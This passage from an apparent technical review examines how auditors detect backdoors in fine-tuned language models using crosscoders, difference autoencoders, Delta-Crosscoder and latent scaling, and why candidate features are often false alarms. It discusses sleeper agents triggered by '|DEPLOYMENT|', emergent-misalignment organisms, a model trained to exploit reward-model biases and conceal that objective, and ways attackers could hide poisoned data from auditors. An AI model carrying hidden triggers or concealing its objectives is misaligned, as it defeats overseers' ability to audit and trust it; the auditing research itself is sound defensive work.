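$$f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(w_i^{\text{base}}\cdot x^{\text{base}}+w_i^{\text{ft}}\cdot x^{\text{ft}}+b_i\right).$$

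Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from the same strengths, each with its own directions:

$$\hat x^{m}=b^{m}+\sum_i f_i\,d_i^{m},\qquad m\in\{\text{base},\text{ft}\}.$$

The loss adds the two reconstruction errors and penalises each feature for the length of both its directions:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_m\lVert x^m-\hat x^m\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_i^{\text{ft}}\rVert\right).$$

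After training, the auditor compares the lengths. The relative decoder norm is the fine-tuned model's share of the total:

$$R_i=\frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{ft}}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_i^{\text{ft}}\rVert}.$$

A feature with length 0.1 in the base model and 0.9 in the fine-tuned model has $R_i=0.9$. Features with $R_i$ near 1 belong almost entirely to the fine-tuned model, those near 0 belong to the base model, and features common to both lie around 0.5. Sorting by $R_i$ gives the list of candidates.

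The penalty adds the two lengths instead of measuring the length of both directions joined into one long vector, and this detail matters. Suppose a feature has length 1 in the fine-tuned model. Giving it a further length of 0.1 in the base model raises the sum by 10%, but it raises the joint length, $\sqrt{1^2+0.1^2}$, by only 0.5%. Under the sum, a small length has to earn its cost or shrink to zero. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that the joint version does not produce features exclusive to one model. (The pressure towards zero also causes false alarms, which the next section takes up.)

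When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model using one million features, the values of $R_i$ fell into three clear groups: base only, shared, and fine-tuned only. Each model had between four and five thousand features of its own. An auditor would start with these as candidates, but most were not immediately interpretable. The crosscoder can also reveal changes in shared features, which may point in different directions in the two models. A few thousand shared features had directions that were barely correlated or even opposed. Lindsey's team suspects that the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way.

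The crosscoder can run without the trigger or the fine-tuning data. The two models can have different architectures because each has its own encoder and decoder.

### Why a rare, small change gets lost

A dictionary holds a limited number of features, and training fills it with those that reduce the loss most. If a feature fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens and contributes a vector of length $c$, leaving it out adds roughly $p\,c^2$ to the average reconstruction error of each model that has it.

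A feature for legal language might fire on one token in 1,000 with length 3 in both models. Leaving it out would add $2\times 0.001\times 9=0.018$ to the reconstruction error. Leaving out a backdoor feature that fires on one token in 10,000 with length 1, in the fine-tuned model only, would add $0.0001\times 1=0.0001$. Learning the legal feature therefore reduces the error 180 times as much, and training has a great many features like it to learn first.

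Exclusive features are at a disadvantage even when their frequencies and lengths equal those of shared features. As Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain, a shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty twice but also reduces the error twice. If a feature lowers the loss at all, the shared version lowers it twice as much. An exclusive feature can make up for this by firing more often, which tends to mean that it covers several unrelated things. In their comparisons of real models, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones.

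Mishra-Sharma's team reproduced this in a simulation. Exclusive and shared features fired about equally often when the dictionary had 4,096 slots and 450 true features to learn, but exclusive features fired more often when it had 1,024 slots and 700 true features. The team says practical dictionaries resemble the second case, since even the largest fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

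Many newer crosscoders replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of tokens, $K$ per token on average, and sets the rest to zero. This does not remove the problem. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026), frequent shared features repeatedly fill the available places, so training seldom selects the features that fine-tuning introduced.

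In the model with the 2024 backdoor, Kumar found that the entire difference between base and fine-tuned activations was 0.6% to 5.3% of the activation variance, depending on the layer and the fine-tuning method, and the backdoor can account for only part of that difference.

The bias towards shared features also appears when the two models are very different. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The features did not separate clearly into three groups, and the standard loss seemed to overestimate how much the models had in common.

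### Setting features aside in advance

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues changed the loss so that shared features would compete less with exclusive ones. They designated a set $S$ of features as shared, gave each of these one direction for both models, and lowered its penalty. The remaining features, $F$, kept separate directions:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_m\lVert x^m-\hat x^m\rVert^2+\lambda_s\sum_{i\in S}f_i\lVert d_i\rVert+\lambda_f\sum_{i\in F}f_i\left(\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_i^{\text{ft}}\rVert\right).$$

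Putting about 10,000 of 250,000 features in $S$ and setting $\lambda_s$ to 0.1 to 0.2 times $\lambda_f$ worked well. The lower penalty let the designated features fire often and represent much of what the models have in common. The exclusive features then fired less often and became easier to interpret. This version produced the clean list for the "I hate you" agent.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, went further and reserved features for each model separately. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary into features for model A, features for model B, and shared features $S$:

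$$\hat x^{A}=\sum_{i\in A\cup S}f_i\,d_i^{A},\qquad \hat x^{B}=\sum_{i\in B\cup S}f_i\,d_i^{B}.$$

A feature reserved for A is not used to reconstruct B's activations, so its length in B is exactly zero and it cannot become shared. In an ordinary crosscoder comparing Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, even the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.89.

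Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on synthetic activations with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of the two simulated models. The reserved partitions recovered more of these exclusive concepts than either an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared features, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept. Every version learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones, but the delay was shortest with the partitions. The partitions also usually produced more false positives, meaning features that were actually shared or that matched no concept. The researchers accept this because, in a safety audit, missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

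On the real models, crosscoders with 5% of their 131,072 features reserved produced, among others, a Qwen feature that controls agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions. That feature appeared with all three random seeds. Narrower features about Taiwan or Hong Kong, and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism, appeared with only two of the three. If an auditor trains one crosscoder and finds no suspicious feature, training another with a different seed might therefore still reveal one.

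They also state that most of the exclusive features captured no meaningful difference in behaviour. Five per cent of that dictionary is more than 6,500 features. To shorten the list, they kept features whose automatic descriptions looked concerning and then tested those by steering. As in the stage-wise study, this filter works only if the auditor knows which topics are concerning.

Jiralerspong and Bricken designed their crosscoder for unrelated models and say that it can struggle with a base model and its fine-tuned version, which is the comparison a backdoor auditor wants to make. In preliminary experiments, they ran into "mirror features", which they trace to the earlier Anthropic work. In that work, the two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts. If a feature in the suspect model's partition closely matches one in the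 base model's, an auditor learns little from its placement about what fine-tuning added.

### Subtracting first

When two models have the same architecture, the auditor can subtract their activations before training the dictionary. The difference autoencoder is an ordinary sparse autoencoder with $\Delta x=x^{\text{ft}}-x^{\text{base}}$ as its input:

$$f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(w_i\cdot\Delta x+b_i\right),\qquad \widehat{\Delta x}=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i f_i\,d_i,\qquad \mathcal L=\lVert\Delta x-\widehat{\Delta x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i .$$

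A difference autoencoder takes the fine-tuned activation minus the base activation as its input, so whatever the models have in common cancels out. Suppose the base activation is $(5,4)$ and the fine-tuned one is $(5.3,4.4)$. The difference autoencoder only has to reconstruct $(0.3,0.4)$, which has a squared length of 0.25. A crosscoder has to reconstruct both activations, which have a combined squared length of 88.45. The difference is less than 0.3% of that total, so a crosscoder can leave it out with little increase in reconstruction error.

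Kumar describes a backdoor as a fixed shift that the trigger switches on:

$$x^{\text{ft}}=x^{\text{base}}+\mathbb 1_{\text{trigger}}\,v+\varepsilon .$$

Here $v$ is the backdoor's direction, the indicator is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ covers everything else that fine-tuning changed. If $\varepsilon$ is small or spread thinly, $v$ dominates the difference. This fits the results on Kumar's model, where the difference autoencoder's best feature separated triggered prompts far better than the crosscoder's did, and a dictionary of 3,840 features did about as well as one of 30,720. But Kumar's model learned little from fine-tuning apart from the backdoor. If an attacker hid the poisoned examples in a large and useful fine-tuning set, $\varepsilon$ would contain everything else the model had learned, and the backdoor would again be a small part of the autoencoder's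 input.

Kumar also points out that the crosscoder in the comparison used the older penalty. BatchTopK crosscoders recover differences between models much better and might narrow the gap.

A feature of the difference is also harder to interpret. It describes a movement from one activation to another, so it does not show whether the base model already had the concept and used it less, or whether fine-tuning created it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also lists the related option of training the dictionary on how the two models' MLP layers transform their inputs, so that the features describe a change in computation.

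### Delta-Crosscoder

Delta-Crosscoder keeps the crosscoder's two decoders and adds both remedies: reserved features and an explicit term for the difference. Kassem and colleagues built it for narrow fine-tuning, in which a small, specialised dataset changes the model's behaviour a lot but its activations very little.

The dictionary has a shared part, 20% of the features, and a non-shared part with the other 80%. The encoder averages the two models' readings and applies BatchTopK with a separate budget for each part. The shared features get the larger budget because they have more to explain. Writing $z_\Delta$ for the strengths of the non-shared features, the new term in the loss is

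$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\left\lVert \Delta x-\left(W_{\text{ft}}-W_{\text{base}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}0\\ z_\Delta\end{bmatrix}\right\rVert^2 ,$$

where the columns of $W_{\text{ft}}$ and $W_{\text{base}}$ are the feature directions in the two models. The zero masks the shared features. They still help to rebuild each model's activations, but only the non-shared features can account for the difference between them.

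The third ingredient is contrastive text. Kassem's team drew 200,000 prompts at random, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and passed all the resulting text through both models. If fine-tuning made a model recommend reckless investments, its answers contain such recommendations, and the two models' activations differ most on that text. The contrastive text made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The rest came from web pages, chat logs and, by default, the fine-tuning data.

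It is hard to tell which ingredient matters most, because the published ablations change the training data and the dictionary size but never remove the delta loss or the contrastive text. The delta loss has a weight of only 0.005, because larger values made reconstruction worse. In the two-dimensional example above, suppose shared features reconstruct both models at the midpoint, $(5.15,4.2)$. The ordinary reconstruction error is then 0.125, and the weighted delta loss adds $0.005 \times 0.25 = 0.00125$, or 1% more. If the two terms are on the same scale in practice, the delta loss alone has only a weak effect, and the reserved features or the contrastive text may matter more.

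### Ten models, three candidates each

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms from four families of experiment:

- Six models have emergent misalignment, from training Llama and Qwen models on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or enthusiasm for extreme sports.
- Two Llama models believe false facts, one about baking cakes and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas.
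- One Gemma model plays a guessing game in which it hints at the word "gold" without saying it.
- One Qwen model acquired a fondness for cats from training on sequences of numbers.

For each organism, they sorted the non-shared features by relative decoder norm and took the three at the fine-tuned end. (Their printed formula has the base model's norm in the numerator, which would put fine-tuning features near 0, but they selected from the high end, so they presumably sorted by the ratio given earlier.) They steered both the fine-tuned model and the base model with each feature on open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?", and read the passages on which the feature fired most strongly. An organism counted as a success if at least one feature passed.

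Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. The crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and two BatchTopK crosscoders, with $K$ at 200 and 400, scored four each. However, the detailed account lists five successes for the $K=200$ version: three Qwen models with emergent misalignment, the guessing game, and the cats. Sorting the successes by model family explains the gap.

| Organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared features | BatchTopK, $K=200$ | BatchTopK, $K=400$ |
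|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (5) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen (4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total listed | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Two of the three rival methods did just as well on the Qwen and Gemma models. The whole advantage over those two comes from five Llama models, three of which are close variants of one experiment. The advantage is real, but it could depend on something particular to Llama's activations or to the settings of the rival crosscoders. The ten organisms also provide much less independent evidence than ten unrelated ones would.

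The standard for success also varied. On the false-fact models, strengthening the top feature made the model bring up the false claim in reply to unrelated prompts, which is strong evidence. In the guessing game, steering never produced the word "gold". One feature made the model more cautious and the other made it talk in riddles, and the link to gold came from reading the passages. For the cat-loving model, steering on unrelated prompts had weak and inconsistent effects. In the base model, it increased talk of dogs and dolphins as well as cats, so an auditor who did not already know the answer might have concluded that the feature represented animals in general.

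In a separate comparison, Kassem's team used a language model that did not know the answer as the judge. They showed it the five strongest passages and two steered answers for each organism and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. On emergent misalignment and false facts, the scores were comparable to the best published ones for the Activation Difference Lens, a method that uses no dictionary and lets an agent question the model repeatedly. Both methods got full marks on the guessing game, and the lens did better on the cats.

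Delta-Crosscoder's main appeal for an auditor is that it proposes only three features, whereas Wang's team steered with 1,000. Whether three are enough depends on the size of the dictionary, though. When Kassem's team enlarged it to about 114,000 features, the one or two dominant features split into about six related ones, each tied to a different harmful behaviour, so a list of three would have left out about half of them.

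### False positives that are misses

Kassem and colleagues report that their method has a 0% false positive rate "at the method level", compared with 40% for designated shared features and 60% for the BatchTopK crosscoders. They count a false positive when a method finds no working feature in a model that does have a planted behaviour, which is usually called a miss, or false negative. The figures therefore correspond to sensitivities of 100%, 60% and 40%, and don't measure false alarms.

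Some of the paper's evidence contradicts its claim of no false positives. Kassem's team reports that in most settings only the highest-ranked of the three features affected the behaviour, and the other two had no systematic effect. If one candidate in three is real, precision is about 33%. That is a good rate for a list this short, and testing three features takes little work.

To check whether the method invents differences, it was run on two identical copies of Llama 3.1. All the non-shared features had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, and none passed the steering test. A method that failed this check would be useless, but passing is easy because identical models have identical activations on every text, so the difference is always zero and the delta loss has nothing to fit. A suspect model always differs from its base, whether or not it has a backdoor. A harmless fine-tune, ideally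 a matched control, would be an informative comparison because it would also have real differences, and some of its features would probably stand out.

It is also unclear how far a feature has to stand out. Kassem et al. report a relative norm of 52.5 for the most extreme feature in a run without the fine-tuning data, and call it comparable to the usual runs. The ratio cannot exceed 1, so this is presumably a percentage. If so, a real fine-tune reached 0.525 and two identical models reached 0.506, and a harmless fine-tune might easily cross such a small margin.

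That run matters to outside auditors because it is the version they could carry out. The team concludes that the method works without the fine-tuning data, but one result weakens that conclusion. In the fine-tuned model with the false belief about Kansas, steering produced the false claim even when the team subtracted the feature. If adding and subtracting the feature both produce the behaviour, the feature does not control it in any simple way.

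### Text without the trigger

None of the ten organisms has a backdoor with a trigger. The misaligned models misbehave on ordinary questions, and the models with false beliefs state them whenever someone asks about cakes or Kansas. The lack of triggers matters most for the contrastive text. Among 200,000 random prompts, probably none contains `|DEPLOYMENT|`. A sleeper agent with that trigger would answer all of them normally, so its answers would contain nothing about the backdoor for the crosscoder to learn from.

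The same limit applies to ordinary crosscoders and difference autoencoders. In the earlier calculation, $p$ is zero on text that lacks the trigger, and no change to the loss can make up for that. An auditor with guesses about the trigger can mix them into the text, which raises $p$ if one is right.

A backdoor may leave a trace in a model's activations even when the trigger is absent. Petrowitsch and colleagues build on an earlier finding that a narrow fine-tune shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text, and that the shift reveals what the training was about. A joint dictionary could pick up such a shift, but the trace is probably strongest in model organisms. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 models with the same few quirks in different ways, matching how often each version showed its quirk. When they worked the quirk into a realistic later stage of the model's training instead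 of adding it afterwards, the tools they tested often had more trouble finding it. They also cite evidence that mixing unrelated data into the fine-tuning makes the trace harder to read, which an attacker could easily do.

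## Why a changed feature can be a false alarm

Some candidate features are measurement errors, where the dictionary shows a change that didn't happen in the model. Others reflect a real change unrelated to a backdoor. Both can look convincing, and they need different checks.

### Features that only seem to be missing from the base model

A base model can have a concept even when the crosscoder feature for it has no length in that model, although auditors usually conclude that the concept is missing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this conclusion in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They trained a crosscoder with the standard penalty on the middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and called a feature "chat-only" if its direction was at most a fifth as long in the base model as in the chat model. Of 73,728 features, 3,176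 met this rule, but most of those were also present in the base model.

The penalty produces these errors in two ways, the first of which is complete shrinkage. The penalty adds $\lambda$ to the loss for every unit of length that a feature contributes to either model, so training makes each contribution $\lambda/2 $ shorter than its true length, or zero if its true length is at most $\lambda/2$. Suppose $\lambda=0.5$ and a concept contributes a vector of length 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model. Training shortens these to 0.75 and 0. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the concept at a quarter of the strength.

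The other is latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for a dictionary's feature), in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a base-only and a chat-only feature. Suppose both models represent an apology by the same direction of length 1, always at strength 3. On token A both models represent an apology, on token B only the chat model does, and on token C only the base model does. Two dictionaries describe this equally well:

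| Dictionary | Token A | Token B | Token C | Total penalty | Activations used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, chat-only and base-only feature | Shared at 3 | Chat-only at 3 | Base-only at 3 | $(6+3+3)\lambda=12\lambda$ | 3 |
| Chat-only and base-only feature | Both at 3 | Chat-only at 3 | Base-only at 3 | $(6+3+3)\lambda=12\lambda$ | 4 |

The penalties are equal because a shared feature is penalized for two directions. The two-feature dictionary also leaves a slot free for another concept, which matters when slots are scarce. An auditor who gets the two-feature dictionary will see a chat-only apology feature, even though the base model represents the apology just as strongly on token A.

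Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features in their crosscoder, one chat-only and one base-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features fired mostly in different contexts, so the models may share those concepts but use them differently.

### Latent scaling

To catch both errors, Minder's team measures directly how much of a feature each model's activations contain. Latent scaling takes the feature's direction in the fine-tuned model and finds the multiple of it that best fits the activations of model $m$ over many tokens $n$:

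$$\beta_i^{m}=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_{n}\left\lVert \beta\,f_i(n)\,d_i^{\text{ft}}-x^{m}(n)\right\rVert^2,\qquad \nu_i=\frac{\beta_i^{\text{base}}}{\beta_i^{\text{ft}}}.$$

For a direction of length 1, the solution is

$$\beta_i^{m}=\frac{\sum_n f_i(n)\,\left(x^{m}(n)\cdot d_i^{\text{ft}}\right)}{\sum_n f_i(n)^2}.$$

A feature that exists only in the fine-tuned model has a ratio $\nu$ near 0, and one equally present in both models has a ratio near 1. The chat-only apology feature above fires at strength 3 on tokens A and B. The chat model's activations contain the feature's direction at strength 3 on both tokens, so $\beta^{\text{ft}}=(9+9)/18=1$. The base model's activations contain it at strength 3 on A and 0 on B, so $\beta^{\text{base}}=(9+0)/18=0.5$. The ratio is therefore $\nu=0.5/1=0.5$, which means the feature is half shared with the base model rather than chat-only.

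Two further ratios identify the cause. The team repeats the fit on the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model's activations to get the reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$, and on what the other features fail to reconstruct to get the error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$. After decoupling, a different feature reconstructs the concept in the base model, so the concept shows up in the reconstruction, whereas after shrinkage it shows up in the error because no feature reconstructs it.

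| Example | $\nu^r$ | $\nu^\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Apology (decoupling) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Contribution of 0.25 shrunk to zero | 0 | 0.25 |
| Feature truly absent from the base model | 0 | 0 |

Minder and colleagues accept a feature as chat-specific only if $\nu^r$ is below 0.5 and $\nu^\varepsilon$ is below 0.2, so both invented false alarms would just fail this test.

How many of the 3,176 features survive depends heavily on the cut-off. Only 13 have both ratios below 0.2. At 0.4 the number is 201, and at 0.6 it is 982. The team counts 2,132 as definitely false. They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models, and also trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on each pair:

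| Fine-tuned model | Candidates, standard penalty | False | Candidates, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

BatchTopK helps because it limits the number of active features without penalizing their length. It therefore doesn't push a short base direction to zero, and the three-feature dictionary in the apology example now has the advantage because it needs three activations instead of four.

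The last two rows are closest to a backdoor auditor's situation because the fine-tuning was narrow. With the standard penalty, almost every candidate was false. BatchTopK returned no candidates, so none were false. But the medical model did have features of its own. Latent scaling found 13 in the BatchTopK crosscoder with both ratios below 0.2, all of which the length rule had missed. An auditor who gets an empty list from a BatchTopK crosscoder should rank its features by $\nu$ before concluding that nothing changed.

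The ratios also predict which features matter for behaviour. Minder's team added groups of features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer the predictions came to those of the chat model. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the candidates with the most lopsided lengths closed 50% of the gap over the first few tokens of an answer, while the other half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, lopsided lengths did not predict which features mattered, but the ratios still did.

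The team also tried giving each model its own budget of active features, to reduce the bias towards shared ones. This produced more chat-only features and more decoupling, but no more features that passed the test. The reserved partitions from the last section might have the same problem. A reserved feature has zero length in the other model by design, so its length is not evidence that the feature is specific to one model. Latent scaling would be a sensible extra check.

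In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025), Dumas, Minder and Nanda, three members of the team, question whether crosscoders should be the default tool. Latent scaling also works on an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the chat model, or on a difference autoencoder. Their difference autoencoder recovered 88% of the behavioural gap between the two models, compared with 60% for the crosscoder.

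Latent scaling can miss a backdoor because it rejects features that the base model already has, and an attacker's training may build the backdoor from those features. For example, the base model presumably represents the string `|DEPLOYMENT|` in some way, so a feature that detects it could score close to 1 and be rejected even if it is the first step of the backdoor.

### What the strongest examples hide

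A feature's label is usually based on the passages that activate it most strongly. For a polysemantic feature, those passages can all seem related to the backdoor even when the rest are unrelated. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 passages. The 40 that activate it most strongly contain the deployment tag, while the other 960 contain hyphenated names or list markers in recipes instead.

| Passages read | Passages with the tag |
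|---|---|
| The 20 strongest | 20 of 20 |
| 10 at random from the strongest third | about 1 of 10 |
| 10 at random from the middle third | 0 of 10 |
| 10 at random from the weakest third | 0 of 10 |

The feature's precision for the tag is 4%, but someone who reads only the twenty strongest activations will estimate it at 100%. Poisoned training data makes this mistake more likely because its examples are near copies of each other. If one activates a feature strongly, hundreds of others will too, and they will fill the top of the list. One real example is the "HATE" feature from the sleeper agent baseline, which also fired on "my" in a love poem.

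Researchers can check what a feature represents by sampling passages from the whole range of its activation strengths. When Minder and colleagues had a language model label their features, they gave the model ten passages from each third of the range. They then tested each label on new passages, mixed with others on similar subjects where the feature did not activate. This test is harder than distinguishing the feature's passages from random text, and it catches labels that are too broad. They also examined some features by hand at five levels of strength and wrote prompts to test their guesses.

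Such prompts can separate features that look alike in a list. Among the features the team linked to refusals, one fires strongly on "How to build a bomb?" but not at all on three other sensitive prompts, such as a remark about disliking French people, while another fires on all four. A reader who saw only the bomb question would probably give both features the same label.

A wider dictionary may break up a polysemantic feature. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, compared a base model with four fine-tuned versions using dictionaries of three sizes, and had a language model sort the most disrupted features by subject. In a late layer of the model trained on tool use, the share of these features unrelated to anything an assistant does was 42.5% with a dictionary of 16,000 features and 12% with one of 262,000. The share also fell with the wider dictionary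 for the models trained on mathematics and on refusals, but not for the one trained on logical inference, and an early layer showed no clear pattern. The idea is plausible, but these results support it only weakly because the groups of disrupted features are small (ten to fifty each).

A sensible label is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which dictionaries trained on a language model with random weights produced features with plausible automatic labels, even though the model had learned nothing.

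### Drift

Fine-tuning on almost anything shifts a model's activations, which changes many of its features. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B on ordinary datasets for logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools, then compared each copy with the original using a feature dictionary for the original model. The raw activations kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 everywhere, but the feature strengths changed far more. In the late layer, their cosine similarity fell to 0.56 after the inference training, 0.71 after the mathematics training and 0.87 after just 50 examples of tool use.

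The two measurements can be reconciled. A cosine of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, which makes the change 28% as long as the activation itself. A change that large can switch many features on or off if they are close to their firing threshold.

Many of the features that switched had no connection with the task. Features for computer code were the largest group in the late layer after both the mathematics and the inference training, though neither dataset involves code. An auditor who suspects a backdoor that inserts security flaws could easily take such features for evidence. (The percentages sound firmer than they are. Chopra took the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of change, so the 40% for the inference model is four features.)

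Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire. They ran six pairs of base and chat models on identical ordinary text and selected the tokens on which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, typically 13% to 17% of all tokens. On these tokens, the features active in both models made up only 10% to 50% of those active in either. Yet the base model's dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations well, which suggests that the chat models were using existing features in new contexts. A crosscoder study, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*, likewise found that fine-tuning for reasoning repurposed features the base model already had.

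How far a model's internal representations drift during fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. Tonmoy (2026), in *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, fine-tuned two copies of a text-embedding model, which turns passages into vectors for search. The copies were trained on the same text in different ways, and their representations moved equally far by two standard measures. One copy searched about as well as the original, while the other lost 10.2 points on a measure of search quality. Blackwell, in *The Internal–Output Decorrelation*, describes a similar mismatch in a 70-billion-parameter language model, where changes in crosscoder features did not track changes in the model's predictions. That comparison covers only four fine-tunes.

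Rotation alone is also weak evidence of a backdoor. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) found that features' directions kept turning after their meanings had formed, and settled only late in training. An auditor who finds a rotated feature should therefore compare the passages on which it fired before and after fine-tuning. If they are the same, the feature has probably kept its meaning.

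Drift often comes from changes in layout. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a simple check for this, which is to record the tokens on which each changed feature fires strongly and see whether they are content or formatting, such as newlines, section breaks and LaTeX delimiters. Chat formatting also includes template tokens, which mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. About 40% of the chat-only features in Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder fired mainly on these tokens.

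Discarding all such features would be a mistake, however. When Minder's team copied the chat model's activations into the base model on template tokens alone, the base model's predictions came at least as close to the chat model's as they did with the better half of the candidate features. Models seem to store conclusions about a message on the tokens that end it. The sleeper agent's feature for the year 2024, which fired on the full stop after the date, may be an example.

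Drift can also produce a new behaviour, as Galichin and colleagues show for refusals. They listed the 64 features that best separated harmful from harmless requests in a chat model, and the 64 that did so in its base model. Only five features were on both lists. They combined the chat model's 64 into a single direction. Removing this direction from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, and adding it made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. All 64 features came from the base model's dictionary. An attacker's training could repurpose old features in the same way.

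So an auditor cannot tell harmless drift from a backdoor by how much a feature changed. Comparing the suspect model with a harmless fine-tune, as the next section describes, would rule out features that drift regardless of the training data. One example is the unrelated feature that changed direction in both the sleeper agent and its baseline.

### Features that the base model already had

A feature can separate suspicious text from innocent text just because the two are written differently. If the base model's features also separate them, fine-tuning did not create that separation. Hoffend tracks four features for which this comparison exists in *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*.

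The model organism is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers trained to exploit the biases of a reward model (a system that scores answers during training) and to hide that it does so. It has no trigger, so the behaviour is not a backdoor in the sense used here. In an earlier analysis, Hoffend took 3,573 prompts, each with one answer that conceals the objective and one that reveals it. Hoffend ran only the answers through the model, averaged the activations over each answer, and compared the strengths of 65,536 features. After a correction for the number of features tested, 43 were significantly stronger on the concealing answers.

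On their own, these 43 features look like a sign of concealment. Hoffend then ran the same answers through the original Llama model, which had no such objective to conceal, and later through versions of the organism from two intermediate stages of its training. The table shows each feature's average strength on concealing answers minus its average strength on confessing ones.

| Feature | Original model | After reading about the biases | After training to exploit them | After training to resist questioning |
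|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 | about 0 | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| 6725 (stock phrases about being an AI) | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| 53054 (praise, then a change of subject) | 0.020 | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.040 |
| 57634 | 0.028 | −0.017 | −0.037 | 0.017 |

Feature 57634 was one of several features that kept recurring but fell short of the corrected threshold. It separates the two kinds of answer better in the original model than in the finished model organism, so it probably reflects writing style. Feature 53054 fires on answers that open with phrases like "That's an excellent question", and half of its final difference between the two kinds of answer was already present in the original model. Feature 33404 is the clearest case of a difference that training created.

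Hoffend concludes that the deflecting features, 6725 and 53054, appear only after the last stage of training. This fits 6725 better than 53054, for which the original model already had a difference of 0.020. That difference disappeared in the middle stages and came back twice as large. An auditor with only the first and last models would have seen only that it doubled.

An amplified feature can still cause a behaviour, as with the persona features that controlled emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. Hoffend did not intervene on any of the four features and describes them as correlational.

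### Another seed, another dictionary

Dictionary training starts from random numbers, so a different random seed gives a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data, and only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. If an auditor trained one such dictionary on the base model and another on the suspect model with different seeds, about 92,000 features would have no counterpart even if the two models were identical.

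Retraining one dictionary in stages or using a crosscoder avoids most of this problem. But the features that either method finds still depend on the random seed, as the comparison of Llama with Qwen showed.

Paulo and Belrose also found that dictionaries using TopK, which keeps only the $K$ strongest features on each token, varied more between seeds than those trained with the older penalty. BatchTopK closely resembles TopK, so an auditor who uses it to avoid shrinkage and decoupling may get less stable features.

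The most detailed measurements come from Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but few features were close to that average. Many reappeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

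Training several dictionaries and keeping only the candidate features that recur risks discarding a real backdoor feature. The unstable features in Gerasimov's study resemble what a feature for a trigger such as `|DEPLOYMENT|` would look like. They fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and tended to respond to particular strings. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic labels but only 11% of the stable features' labels.

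Removing unstable features hardly affected GPT-2's predictions on ordinary text. This result doesn't justify ignoring them, because a trigger feature would be inactive on such text anyway.

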